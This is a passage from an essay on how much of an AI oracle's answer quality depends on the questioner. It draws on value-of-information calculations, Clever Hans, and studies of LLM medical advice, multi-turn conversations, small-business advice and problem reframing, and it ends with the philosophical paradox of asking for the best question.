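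The last step is to judge whether the answer meets the need by comparing it with the situation that started the enquiry. People can easily compare it with the question instead. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, distinguishes between resolving a problem, where analysts rework a problem they had structured correctly, and unsolving it, where they drop a solution because they had formulated the wrong problem. If nurse visits don't reduce readmissions, the hospital could resolve the problem by trying longer visits, or unsolve it by asking whether readmissions had really gone up. The managers can't tell from the failure alone which to do, and if they have spent a year on nurse visits, they will probably try longer visits first.

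The steps don't have to come in this order. *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”* describes an employee who sees an advertisement for payroll software and realises only then that her firm's payroll system is poor. She finds the problem and a possible solution together, without having formulated a problem first. An oracle's answer could have the same effect if it mentioned something the questioner hadn't been looking for. The employee still has to judge that the software would be useful to her firm.

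### Two ways to score a question

Once the managers have a list of explanations, they can use standard methods to compare the questions they could ask about them. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2018) reviews research that treats people as intuitive scientists who choose questions this way. In the paper's example, somebody wonders why a cat is in a bag. Perhaps the bag smells interesting, something scared the cat, or the cat's owner wants to sell it. Depending on which of these seem likely, the best question might be whether there was food in the bag, whether there was a loud noise, or whether the owner is short of money.

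A calculation like this needs a set of hypotheses, a set of possible questions, a model of how likely each answer is, and a measure of how much each answer is worth.

One common measure is **expected information gain**, the expected drop in uncertainty by which Bengio and colleagues would choose experiments. It starts from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If P(h) is the probability of explanation h, then

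H = −Σ P(h) · log₂ P(h), summed over all the explanations.

The result is in bits, and it is zero when one explanation is certain. For a question Q with possible answers a,

EIG(Q) = H(before asking) − Σ P(a) · H(after answer a), summed over all the answers.

The other measure is the **value of information**, the amount by which a question should improve the decision that follows. Let V be the expected payoff of the best available action, given what the person currently believes:

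V = the largest value, over the available actions d, of Σ P(h) · payoff(d, h).

The value of asking is then

VOI(Q) = Σ P(a) · V(after answer a) − V(before asking), summed over all the answers.

If no possible answer would make the person choose differently, the value of information is zero, however much she would learn.

### Three causes and one programme

Suppose the hospital's managers think that exactly one of three causes explains the rise. They give a probability of 0.5 to staff explaining medicines poorly, 0.3 to patients going home too early and 0.2 to a change in the rule for counting readmissions. They are considering a programme of nurse visits. If either of the first two causes is the right one, the programme would help and the hospital would gain 10. If only the counting rule changed, there was no real rise to fix, and the hospital would lose 40 by taking nurses off the wards.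 Doing nothing has a value of 0.

If the managers don't ask a question, the programme's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so they have no reason to prefer it to doing nothing.

Now they ask an oracle that always answers correctly, "Is it the medicines?" Half the time the answer is yes, and they adopt the programme and gain 10. If the answer is no, early discharge has a probability of 0.6 and the counting rule 0.4, so the programme's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40, or −10, and they do nothing. The question is therefore worth 0.5 × 10, or 5. It also removes one bit of uncertainty, because entropy falls from 1.49 bits to an average of 0.49.

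If they ask, "Is it the counting rule?", the answer is no with a probability of 0.8, and the programme is then certain to pay 10. If the answer is yes, they do nothing. This question is worth 8, although it yields only 0.72 bits. The same calculation gives figures for the other questions they might ask:

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the medicines? | 1.00 | 5 |
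| Is it early discharge? | 0.88 | 3 |
| Is it the counting rule? | 0.72 | 8 |
| Which of the three is it? | 1.49 | 8 |

The least informative of the yes-or-no questions is the most valuable. A question scores higher on information gain if it distinguishes poor explanations from early discharge, but that distinction makes no difference to these managers because the programme deals with both. Asking for the exact cause wouldn't help them any more, since the answer to the question about the counting rule already gives them everything that affects the decision. The exact cause would matter if they could choose between two cheaper programmes, one for medicines and one for early discharge.

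### Leaving out the counting rule

Suppose instead that nobody thinks of the counting rule. The managers have two causes on their list and rescale the probabilities to add up to one, which gives 0.625 for the medicines and 0.375 for early discharge. The programme now seems certain to gain them 10. Asking "Is it the medicines?" would still yield 0.95 bits, but this and every other question about the causes has zero value, because no answer they can foresee would change their decision. They adopt the programme without asking anything, and lose 40 if the counting rule was the real cause.

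The arithmetic is correct in both versions. By the original probabilities, the managers who forgot the counting rule can expect 0 from the programme, while those who remembered it and asked about it can expect 8. The first group also had an oracle, which would have answered the question about the counting rule just as well for them. They could have calculated the value of every question on their list without finding any sign that one was missing.

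One precaution is to put "something else" on the list, which can work very well. If the managers give it a probability of 0.2 and assume that the programme would lose 40 in that case, then asking whether the cause is one of the two they know about is worth 8, the same as the question they didn't think of. But the payoff for an unknown cause is hard to estimate. If they assume that the programme would only waste a little money and lose 2, the same question is worth 0.4, and they may not ask it.

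Economists have tried to measure the value of having a possibility in mind. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, separates the gain from considering every possibility from the gain of then learning which one is true. For example, a street trader can earn 2 a day by filling her stall with sunglasses when it is sunny or umbrellas when it is wet. Half the days are wet, but it has never occurred to her that it might rain, so she always sells sunglasses and averages 1. With rain in mind and a perfect forecast, she would average 2.

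Her stall determines how the extra 1 divides between knowing that it might rain and having the forecast. If each umbrella takes the place of a pair of sunglasses, knowing that it might rain doesn't raise her average until she also has the forecast, so all the value comes from the forecast. If she has room for a full stock of both, knowing that it might rain is enough and the forecast adds nothing. Quiggin proves that for a broad class of choices these two values add up to a constant.

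The hospital is like the trader with the small stall. Thinking of the counting rule is valuable only because it lets the managers ask about it. Without the question it is worth nothing, because the programme and doing nothing both then have an expected payoff of 0. If the possible loss were 60 instead of 40, thinking of the rule would be worth 4 even without a question, since the managers would drop a programme with an expected payoff of −4. But only somebody who already knows about a cause can work out what the managers would gain by hearing of it.

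A correct answer can even do harm. In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis (2015) shows that information can have negative value for people who are unaware of some possibilities, and traces this to a misunderstanding of what changes in their awareness reveal. In the standard theory, the value of information is never negative, because people can ignore what they learn.

The hospital can also come to harm in a simpler way. Imagine a programme that deals only with medicines. It gains the hospital 10 if they are the cause and loses it 40 otherwise. Managers who have forgotten the counting rule will turn it down, because early discharge seems too likely. But suppose they ask whether the cause is early discharge, and the oracle correctly says no. They then conclude that the medicines must be the cause and adopt the programme. By the original probabilities, asking the question has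 lowered their expected payoff from 0 to −3.

The formulas can rank questions only after someone has supplied the possibilities and the payoffs. Psychologists depend on the same inputs when they judge other people's questions. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, participants see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Logically, they should turn over the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose the A, many choose the 2 and few choose the 7.

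Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater reanalysed the puzzle in 1994, as Coenen and colleagues describe. They assumed that people were comparing the rule with the possibility that the letters and numbers were unrelated, and that vowels and even numbers were rare. On those assumptions the 2 has a higher expected information gain than the 7, so the popular choice makes sense. The participants' choices are the same in both analyses, so whether they asked a good question depends on which hypotheses the theorist assumes they had in mind. Coenen and colleagues also point out that people don't always begin an enquiry with an explicit set of hypotheses, in which case there may be nothing to put into the formula.

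### Asking the system for possibilities

The oracle's defender has a good reply to the story of the missing rule. The managers could have asked the oracle what might explain a rise in readmissions. A system trained on a wide range of texts would probably list changes in how readmissions are counted, and it wouldn't have the pharmacist's habit of considering medicines first. The oracle would then do part of the framing that the sceptic said the questioner had to do herself.

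*The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for medical diagnosis that works partly like this. A language model takes what is known about a patient and lists the most probable diagnoses with a score for each, so nobody has to supply a complete list in advance. The system then simulates what various questions and tests might reveal, and selects the one with the highest expected information gain after a deduction for cost. It repeats this until one diagnosis passes a confidence threshold. If the budget runs out first, it gives no diagnosis. In simulated cases, the system gathered more relevant information at lower cost than the methods the paper compares it with. It chooses tests as well as answering questions, so it isn't strictly an oracle, but an oracle could recommend the same tests to a doctor.

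The system can also make the hospital's mistake. Cooper and colleagues divide each score by the total so that the scores add up to one, which gives any illness outside the list a probability of zero. They also simulate test results only for illnesses on the list, so the value they calculate for a test ignores its chance of revealing something else. The omission may be temporary, because the model draws up a new list after each result and a strange result may suggest a new illness. But like the managers, the system might be confident enough to stop before that happens.

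Before the system began, the researchers had also made diagnosis the aim and set the costs, the budget and the threshold. Because the system scores tests by information gain, it may spend money on telling apart two illnesses that have the same treatment. To avoid that, someone would have to add payoffs, and a patient's payoffs depend partly on which side effects she would put up with.

Suppose a manager reports only that readmissions have gone from 11% to 14%, and the oracle suggests checking the counting rule. The oracle deserves credit for the step that might have cost the hospital 40. The manager noticed the rise and chose to pursue it, but she didn't pick out the fact that mattered. She still has to take the suggestion seriously enough to ring the records office, because the oracle can't find out for itself whether the rule changed. Whether a system could go further and supply the question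 itself is harder to settle.

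## How much of an answer's quality comes from the questioner

If the hospital manager had described her problem differently, the same oracle might have given her a better answer. Researchers can measure how much the answer's quality depends on the questioner by keeping the oracle fixed and changing who prepares the question. Since the oracle stays the same, it can't be the reason if the results get worse.

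More than a century ago in Berlin, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. A committee of experts could find no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans did well when the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, but failed if either condition was missing. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was doing this.

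A typed question can reveal a lot to an oracle that reads text, even though the oracle can't see the questioner's posture. A woman who asks whether her husband's fever, stiff neck and dislike of bright light could be meningitis has already picked out the three symptoms that matter and named the disease. The comparison with Clever Hans is limited, because he couldn't do arithmetic at all, while a system that can name the disease from the symptoms clearly has some medical knowledge. Pfungst's method is still useful, because it shows how well the system answers without the questioner's knowledge.

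A drop in accuracy can have several causes. Suppose a man asks an oracle about his leaking washing machine. He may leave out a fact, forgetting to mention that it leaks only when it drains. He may word the question poorly, writing that "the thing at the back" has gone again. He may be working on the wrong problem, asking how to seal the door when the water is coming from a pipe in the wall. Or he may misuse a good answer, choosing the door seal from further down the list when the oracle has correctly suggested a new hose. The leak continues in all four cases, so the result alone doesn't show which mistake he made.

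### Ten medical cases

The clearest comparison is an Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which tested 1,298 people in the UK. It first appeared in 2025 as a preprint titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

Each participant read a description of somebody's symptoms, then said which conditions might explain them and what the person should do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had prepared ten such scenarios and agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a health website.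 The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models, given the written scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group on either measure. They were worse at naming conditions, so Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. This result contradicts the oracle's defender, who expected a good system to remain useful when a novice replaces an expert.

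The drop is much larger for naming the condition, at about 60 percentage points, than for choosing a course of action. The models were already poor at choosing a course of action when they had the whole scenario, so the questioners are not solely responsible for bad advice about whether to call an ambulance.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), which summarised the paper for the press, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading information. In one gallstones case, the participant described severe stomach pain after a takeaway but didn't say where it hurt. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

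Wording mattered too, sometimes far more than it should have. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain in very similar messages, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The first participant made no obvious mistake, and a system this sensitive to small changes in wording would be a problem even for a careful questioner.

Many participants also failed to use good answers. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, far more often than participants put one in their final answers. So about half of the 60 points was lost before the right condition came up and the rest afterwards, though this can only be approximate because the 94.9% is an average for all three models. Participants were also less careless than this division suggests, because a model might list the right condition beside two wrong ones,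 and someone without medical training would have little basis for choosing.

### Who judged what was relevant

The participants had every relevant fact in front of them, so these results may support the sceptic less than they seem to. One scenario describes a student who gets a terrible headache on a night out. It mentions that looking down is painful, which matters, but also that he drinks regularly, lives with six friends and has just finished stressful exams, which could easily mislead someone. A participant could have copied the whole description into the chat without deciding which details were important. When the researchers did this, the models did very well.

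In this study, then, people made the results worse by selecting facts for the machine. The models were better than the participants at picking out what mattered from a page that mixed useful details with distracting ones. The sceptic can still fairly object that doctors decided what went on the page. A real student with a headache has no page to copy, so he would have to notice that looking down hurts and think it worth mentioning. But this objection is narrower than the original claim, since the doctors left some irrelevant details in.

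All three models came out in spring 2024, so they are several generations old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the whole experiment with leading models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models might reduce the loss by asking about symptoms that people leave out. It is less clear that they would help people choose from a list of plausible diagnoses, the step that accounted for about half of the loss.

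### The same facts in pieces

People rarely type everything they know in one message. They start with a rough request and add details as they think of them, as the oracle's defender imagined someone doing with an open-ended problem. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested whether giving the same facts gradually affects the answer in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task and split each into pieces. One original is a math problem about how long Jay will need to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

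The researchers compared three ways of presenting each task. The model got the original instruction, or all the pieces as a list in one message, or at most one piece per message. The list is an important control. If splitting and rewording the instruction had lost information, models would have done badly with the list as well. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest of the 15 models, show that this wasn't the problem:

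| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Issuing software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describing data in a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all the models, the list averaged 95.1% of the original's score, while the step-by-step version scored 39% lower than the original. This drop occurred even with only two messages, and even with models that reason at length before answering.

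Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate a model's best performance from its consistency. When the facts came in pieces, the models' best runs got about 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and stick to it when later messages contradicted it.

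On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 when it got the facts in a list and 59.1 when they were spread over a conversation. When the simulated user restated all the facts at the end of the conversation, the average rose only to 76.6. The model then had the same facts as in the list, so its own earlier attempts probably account for much of the remaining gap.

The questioner made no substantive mistake here. Another language model played the user. It had the full instruction and would have revealed all of it by the end if necessary, so missing facts can't explain the drop. A poor choice of problem can't explain it either, because the researchers took the problem from an existing test. The results do depend on when the questioner gives each detail. They also show that when someone adds a detail late, such as the melting snowballs, a bad answer can be the machine's fault even if it looks like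 the questioner's.

This weakens the defender's argument that a poor question does little harm because people can quickly ask a better one. In these conversations, the earlier exchange often made the later answer worse. Users can fix this by starting again with everything in one message. Bengio's Scientist AI would start fresh with every query because it keeps no memory between them, so an earlier guess couldn't affect later answers.

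The simulation differs from real conversations in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Laban and Hayashi think they probably underestimated the problem, because real conversations wander and may never include all the necessary facts. But the simulated user only supplied the next piece of information, while a real user who sees a bad guess might correct it before it does more damage.

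### Advice for small businesses

The medical participants and the simulated users were given their tasks, but people in a field experiment in Kenya had to decide for themselves what to ask about. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. They randomly gave 322 of them access to a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, sent the others a standard business guide, which almost nobody used, and tracked revenues and profits.

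On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the experiment earned about 15% more than comparable owners without the assistant, while those below the median earned about 8% less. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. The difference between the two groups is also statistically significant, and the researchers had planned to test for it.

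This is almost a fixed-model comparison because everybody used the same assistant, and the results depended on who used it. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign business skill, so the stronger owners may have differed in other ways, such as having money to act on a suggestion.

The difference between stronger and weaker owners' results doesn't appear to come from their questions or the assistant's advice, according to the version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* that *Management Science* accepted. That version attributes the difference to which advice the owners chose to implement, and puts the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10%. A February 2024 version had reported that weaker owners did worse because they sought help with more challenging tasks, but the researchers dropped this explanation later that year.

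The evidence for the later explanation comes from the messages. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, asked about similar topics, and wrote questions of about the same length, 14 words on average. Otis and colleagues also trained a program to predict an owner's group from their messages. It was right 49.2% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. The same method also failed on the assistant's replies.

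The groups did differ in what they changed afterwards. The assistant usually offered three to five suggestions per question, so a typical owner got both good and bad ideas. Weaker owners with the assistant became about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising, over a base of 39%. Stronger owners described changes that suited their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories in his internet café after the assistant suggested it, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

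This looks like misuse of good answers, or at least a failure to reject bad ones. But I would be cautious about ruling out the questions as a cause. The researchers changed their minds after looking at the same kind of data, and their program's accuracy had a confidence interval from 42% to 58%, so it could have missed a modest difference.

A larger sample also wouldn't show whether people asked about the right problem. Suppose two restaurant owners send identical messages asking how to attract more customers, and get identical advice. One has empty tables, but the other is full every lunchtime and loses money on each plate, so she has asked about the wrong problem. If she then cuts her prices, someone comparing only the texts would conclude that she asked the same question as a successful owner and chose badly, because they would have to look at her accounts to find her real mistake.

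As Otis and colleagues point out, the assistant learned about each business only from what the owner wrote. Some owners explained a good deal. Otis and colleagues cite the owner of a motorcycle spares shop who reported that customers were going to competitors even though prices and quality were the same. This owner had noticed the loss and ruled out two explanations before asking for help. But an adviser would need more than a few sentences to tell whether a discount would bring those customers back or just reduce the profit on the ones who remain.

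Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helps weaker workers more. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Researchers who ask people to write a press release have already decided that one is needed, and most of what the AI produces will be useful. A business owner who asks for advice has to work out which suggestion fits. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access." These results suggest that a novice gains most from an oracle when somebody else has already found the problem.

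### Finding a new way to see the problem

None of these experiments isolates the effect of framing. Sabbah and Li (2025) address framing directly in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, a conceptual paper with two worked examples and no experiment. They suggest that language models can help people search for problems and see them differently, while people choose which problem to pursue and refine its definition.

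For example, the design researcher Kees Dorst has described how designers came to treat Kings Cross, a Sydney nightlife district with a history of violence, as though it were hosting a music festival. Festival organisers expect a crowd and plan how people will get home and what they will do while they wait, so the designers could consider transport and entertainment as well as policing.

Sabbah and Li described the violence to o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and asked it for other ways to see the situation. It suggested, in turn, "complex urban dynamics", socio-environmental interactions, a perspective based on media narratives, and a "dynamic urban laboratory". It produced something close to what the authorities eventually did only after they asked it to think of the district as a music festival. They conclude that the model's own contributions were fairly conventional and that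 the human idea was pivotal.

The researchers published their prompts, so it is easy to see what they contributed and what the model did. But they already knew the answer they were hoping for, as von Osten did. Without that knowledge, they might have stopped at the urban laboratory or never mentioned a festival. The example also doesn't show that a machine couldn't have suggested a festival unprompted, because the researchers tried only one model a handful of times. If it had, it might have been repeating Dorst's published account.

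Their other example is an invented company whose productivity app is losing users. The model summarises customer complaints and suggests that the screen is cluttered. The team asks it to reframe the problem, and they arrive at the mental effort of navigating the app. The team also asks about poor connections between the app and other tools. The model then simulates the reactions of 30 invented customers, and the team decides to work on the connections. The example explains the proposed method well, but nobody can find out whether the team chose the right problem, because the app and its users aren't real.

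*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the same step experimentally, comparing several ways for designers to use a language model when restating a design problem. None improved the quality of the designers' problem statements, and the gap between experienced and inexperienced designers grew. As in Kenya, the people who already had good judgement seem to have been better placed to use the model. The designers started from a stated problem, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would affect people who have yet to notice a problem.

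### Repairs that users don't notice

It can be hard to see how much people contribute when a machine appears to work well. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that users constantly make up for what a machine lacks, which he called repair, and that they overlook this work because it comes so easily to them.

Collins discusses the pocket calculator. Its user has to turn a situation into numbers, press the right keys and make sense of the display, though most people would say the calculator can do arithmetic. Suppose ten guests need taxis that each take four people. The calculator shows 2.5, and the host orders three taxis. He doesn't feel he has corrected a mistake, and he will probably say the calculator told him how many to order. Anyone who grew up around taxis can make this correction, so it doesn't look like a skill. Collins thought people learn such things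 by living in a society, which machines don't do.

His argument gives the sceptic a reason why oracles might look more competent than they are. If an experienced doctor ignores an oracle's silly suggestion and asks a sharper question, she may remember the consultation as a success for the machine. Her repairs would show only if someone who couldn't make them took her place. That is roughly what happened in the Oxford study, where participants often couldn't tell the right diagnosis from the others. The stronger Kenyan owners may also have been making repairs when they ignored advice to cut prices.

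Repair is different from what von Osten did. He gave the answer away before the horse had finished tapping, while the host with the taxis fixes an answer that the calculator actually computed. A questioner can do both in one conversation, for example by hinting at the diagnosis she suspects and then overlooking the parts of the reply that don't fit. The Oxford design mostly removes the hints, because lay participants didn't know the diagnosis, and makes repair much harder. It therefore can't show how much hints and repair each contribute when a doctor uses the same model.

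Collins was writing about machines that did very little repair. A language model will usually understand a question full of spelling mistakes, and it would probably tell the host to order three taxis. If someone asks when the chemist on Mill Road opens and the model replies that it has closed for good, the model has repaired the question. People and machines now both do repair, so anyone working out who deserves credit has to count both. The sceptic is right that successful conversations contain unrecorded human work, but they may also contain unrecorded work by the machine.

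### What a drop in accuracy can prove

It is tempting to turn these results into a percentage and say that the questioner supplies, for example, 60 points of the quality of a diagnosis. But that figure would depend on which system she used. Imagine testing a novice and an expert, each with a weak system and a strong one, and getting these invented scores:

| Who asks | Weak system | Strong system |
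|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 35% |
| Expert | 40% | 95% |

Replacing the novice with the expert adds 60 points with the strong system and 10 with the weak one. Replacing the weak system with the strong one adds 55 points for the expert but only 5 for the novice. Reaching 95% takes both the expert and the strong system, so there is no correct way to divide the score between them. A fixed-model comparison measures how much changing the questioner matters for that model and that set of tasks.

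It also doesn't show whether a person has to do the questioner's work. If a restaurant's food gets worse when the chef takes a day off, we learn that the chef matters, but another chef might do just as well. To find out whether a machine could do the questioner's work, researchers have to give that work to a machine.

Bean and colleagues also used a language model to play the participants. It read the same scenarios, chatted with the same medical models and gave a final answer. These simulated participants named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, well above the rate for real participants. The researchers and Nature Asia both warn that a company that tested its chatbot on simulated patients would have badly overestimated how well it works with people. The result also matters to the dispute about oracles, because a machine did the questioner's job of passing on facts and choosing among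 answers better than the human participants did. It still fell far short of the models that had read the whole scenario.

Laban and Hayashi also tested giving a little of the work to software, which automatically repeated everything the user had already revealed in each new message. GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1 to 65.3, but most of the loss remained. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the Kenyan study's researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests giving an assistant an owner's financial data so that it can filter out advice that doesn't fit. That might have helped the restaurant owner who was losing money on every plate, although someone would still have had to provide the accounts.

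So the sceptic can't conclude from a drop in accuracy that machines have a permanent limit. But this gives the defender little support, because if another program has to prepare the questions, the success is due to both programs, and the oracle on its own still needs someone to ask it good questions.

The studies also differ in which of the five steps they reach, from noticing a problem to judging the answer:

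| Study | What somebody had settled beforehand | Steps the results reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | That someone is ill, and which facts appear in the description | Specifying and judging |
| Laban and Hayashi | The whole task and the test of success | Specifying, mainly the timing of the facts |
| Otis and colleagues | Little beyond the aim of a more profitable business | Judging most directly, with selecting, framing and specifying mixed together |
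| Sabbah and Li | The problem, and for Kings Cross also a successful way to frame it | Framing, by example only |
| Shin and colleagues | A stated design problem | Framing |

The evidence is strongest for the last two steps, specifying and judging. Researchers can find missing symptoms and badly chosen advice in a transcript or a survey. They often can't tell when someone has worked on the wrong problem, because the question can be clear and the answer correct. The Kenyan owners had to notice their own problems, but an owner who never realised that her best customers had stopped coming wouldn't have sent a message about it, so the researchers would have no record of that problem.

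## Asking the oracle what to ask, and letting it ask back

Someone who doesn't know what to ask an oracle could ask it what to ask. The hospital manager could type "What should I be asking about these readmissions?" and let the machine find the question. If such meta-questions worked well enough, they would undermine the sceptic's argument, because the oracle would be finding problems while still only answering questions. Philosophers have considered an extreme version, in which the answerer knows everything but will answer only once.

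### One question for an angel

In *The Paradox of the Question*, Markosian (1997) tells a story about an angel who appears at a philosophy conference and offers to answer one question truthfully. The philosophers have a day to choose the question. Somebody suggests asking whether to check a car's oil when the engine is hot or cold. The others want to learn something important but don't know which important question would be best.

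They can't ask what the best question is and what its answer is, because those are two questions. If they ask only for the best question, they will have used up their chance to ask it. If they ask only for its answer, they may hear "seven" and have no idea what it means. A young logician suggests asking for an ordered pair (two items in a fixed order): the best question they could ask and its answer. The angel replies that the pair consists of the question they have just asked and the answer he is now giving, and then he disappears.

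Sider (1997), in *On the Paradox of the Question*, points out that the angel got it wrong. His reply is worthless, so the logician's question can't have been the best one if that was its answer. But correcting the angel doesn't remove the puzzle, which Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011), in *The Paradox of the Question*, set out as a paradox:

1. Suppose the logician's question is the best one.
2. It must have an answer, because a question without one would be useless to ask.
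3. The answer must be a pair made up of the logician's question and that same answer, which tells the philosophers nothing.
4. A question with a worthless answer isn't the best, so the supposition was false.
5. Suppose instead that another question is the best, such as how to end world hunger.
6. The logician's question would then get the philosophers the solution to world hunger, and also tell them that this was the best thing to ask about.
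7. They would learn more that way than by asking about world hunger directly, so that question isn't the best either.

Steps 5 to 7 work for any other question, so the logician's question seems to be the best after all. Wasserman and Whitcomb avoid this conclusion by rejecting the unstated assumption that exactly one question is better than all the others. If there is no such question, the logician's request has a false presupposition, and an honest angel would say that there is no such pair. They also notice that step 7 depends on what the philosophers want. Someone who only wants to end world hunger gains nothing by also hearing that this was the best thing to ask about.

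Sider found a version that is harder to escape. Suppose the philosophers ask for a pair consisting of *one of* the best questions and its answer. If their request is itself among the best questions, the angel could again reply with the useless pair. A plain question about world hunger doesn't carry that risk, so it is better than the request, which therefore isn't among the best. But then the pair has to contain some other question, which removes the risk. The request now seems as good as whichever question it would reveal, which puts it back among the best. Sider did not know how to resolve this.

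Wasserman and Whitcomb suggest two ways out. There may be no best question, because for every question there is a better one. Or the risk of a useless answer may not be special to this question, since an unhelpful angel could also reply that the solution to world hunger is the solution to world hunger. The second suggestion seems stronger, because the first has trouble with a case Sider considers, in which the philosophers have 15 seconds to speak. Only finitely many English questions fit into 15 seconds, so unless "better than" is circular, at least one of them is not worse than any other.

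### What counts as beneficial

If he met the angel, Sider would ask for the true proposition that we would benefit most from being told. He wouldn't have to worry about hearing "seven", because a bare number wouldn't help anyone much.

In *The Best Question*, Varzi (2001) would ask the angel not for a single truth but for every truth that fits within a certain number of words from a fixed vocabulary, with the most beneficial first. The order matters because we could miss an urgent warning among the trivia, such as one we need within a year to avoid blowing up the planet. He then asks for each answer to come with its question, which would help people find what they need. He admits that he is relying on the angel to cooperate, since she could still deliver the list too slowly for anyone to hear the first item. Wasserman and Whitcomb try to remove that risk with a very long question, worded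 so that an unhelpful reply would usually be false.

Clever wording may therefore solve the self-reference puzzle, but all these questions depend on the angel knowing what is beneficial. Sider measures a question by how much the human race would benefit from the answer, while Wasserman and Whitcomb say that its quality presumably depends on the questioner's interests. A shopkeeper would benefit a great deal from learning why her regulars have left, but the human race would benefit more from an answer about malaria.

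In the story, we can assume the angel knows the right ranking. An oracle would need a standard of worth for judging which questions are better to ask, and the word "beneficial" doesn't provide one. Suppose a town council asks for the most beneficial truth about its budget. The oracle could explain how to keep the library open, or how to cut taxes by closing it. Both explanations might be accurate, so the oracle couldn't choose between them on accuracy alone.

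### When there is no limit on questions

If the philosophers had been allowed two questions, they could have used the first to find out which question was best and the second to ask it. With hundreds, they wouldn't have needed the best one, because a fairly good question would use up only one of their chances and might lead to a better question. People who use an oracle can normally ask it many questions, so the paradox doesn't stop them in practice from asking it what to ask.

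The philosophers' angel presumably knows all about the people he is talking to, but an oracle won't know that the ward lost its pharmacist in February unless the hospital manager mentions it. Cooper and colleagues, who built the diagnostic system described earlier, call this kind of unwritten knowledge "institutional" and point out that a language model can get it only by asking the people who have it.

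The manager also has to recognise a good question when the oracle suggests one. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: people have no need to search for what they know, and they can't search for what they don't know because they wouldn't know what to look for. Plato's answer is that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to be reminded.

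Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave a different answer in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He thought people know more than they can put into words. A scientist who has found a good problem senses that something is hidden there, and can feel herself getting closer to it before she can say what it is. If Polanyi was right, a questioner may know something that matters to the search but be unable to type it into an oracle.

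Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a way to test candidates. A schoolchild looking for the two primes that multiply to 8,633 can try one pair after another until the product is right. This needs no special sense of what is hidden, and a machine can do it too.

Simon's reply works well once somebody has stated a problem and there is a way to test answers to it. It helps less with choosing the problem, because the manager can't check by multiplying whether "Has the counting rule changed?" is worth asking. She may still see at once that it is, since people often recognise a good idea they would never have had themselves. That is the best reason to expect meta-questions to help. But recognition can fail, as it did in the Oxford study when people had the right diagnosis in a list and chose another.

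### Asking back

Varzi quotes a maxim from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel that a foolish question gets a foolish answer. An oracle could do better, even if nobody asks it for a better question. It could ask the questioner what she means, correct a false presupposition, or volunteer a fact she didn't request. To do any of these, it only needs to write to the person who asked.

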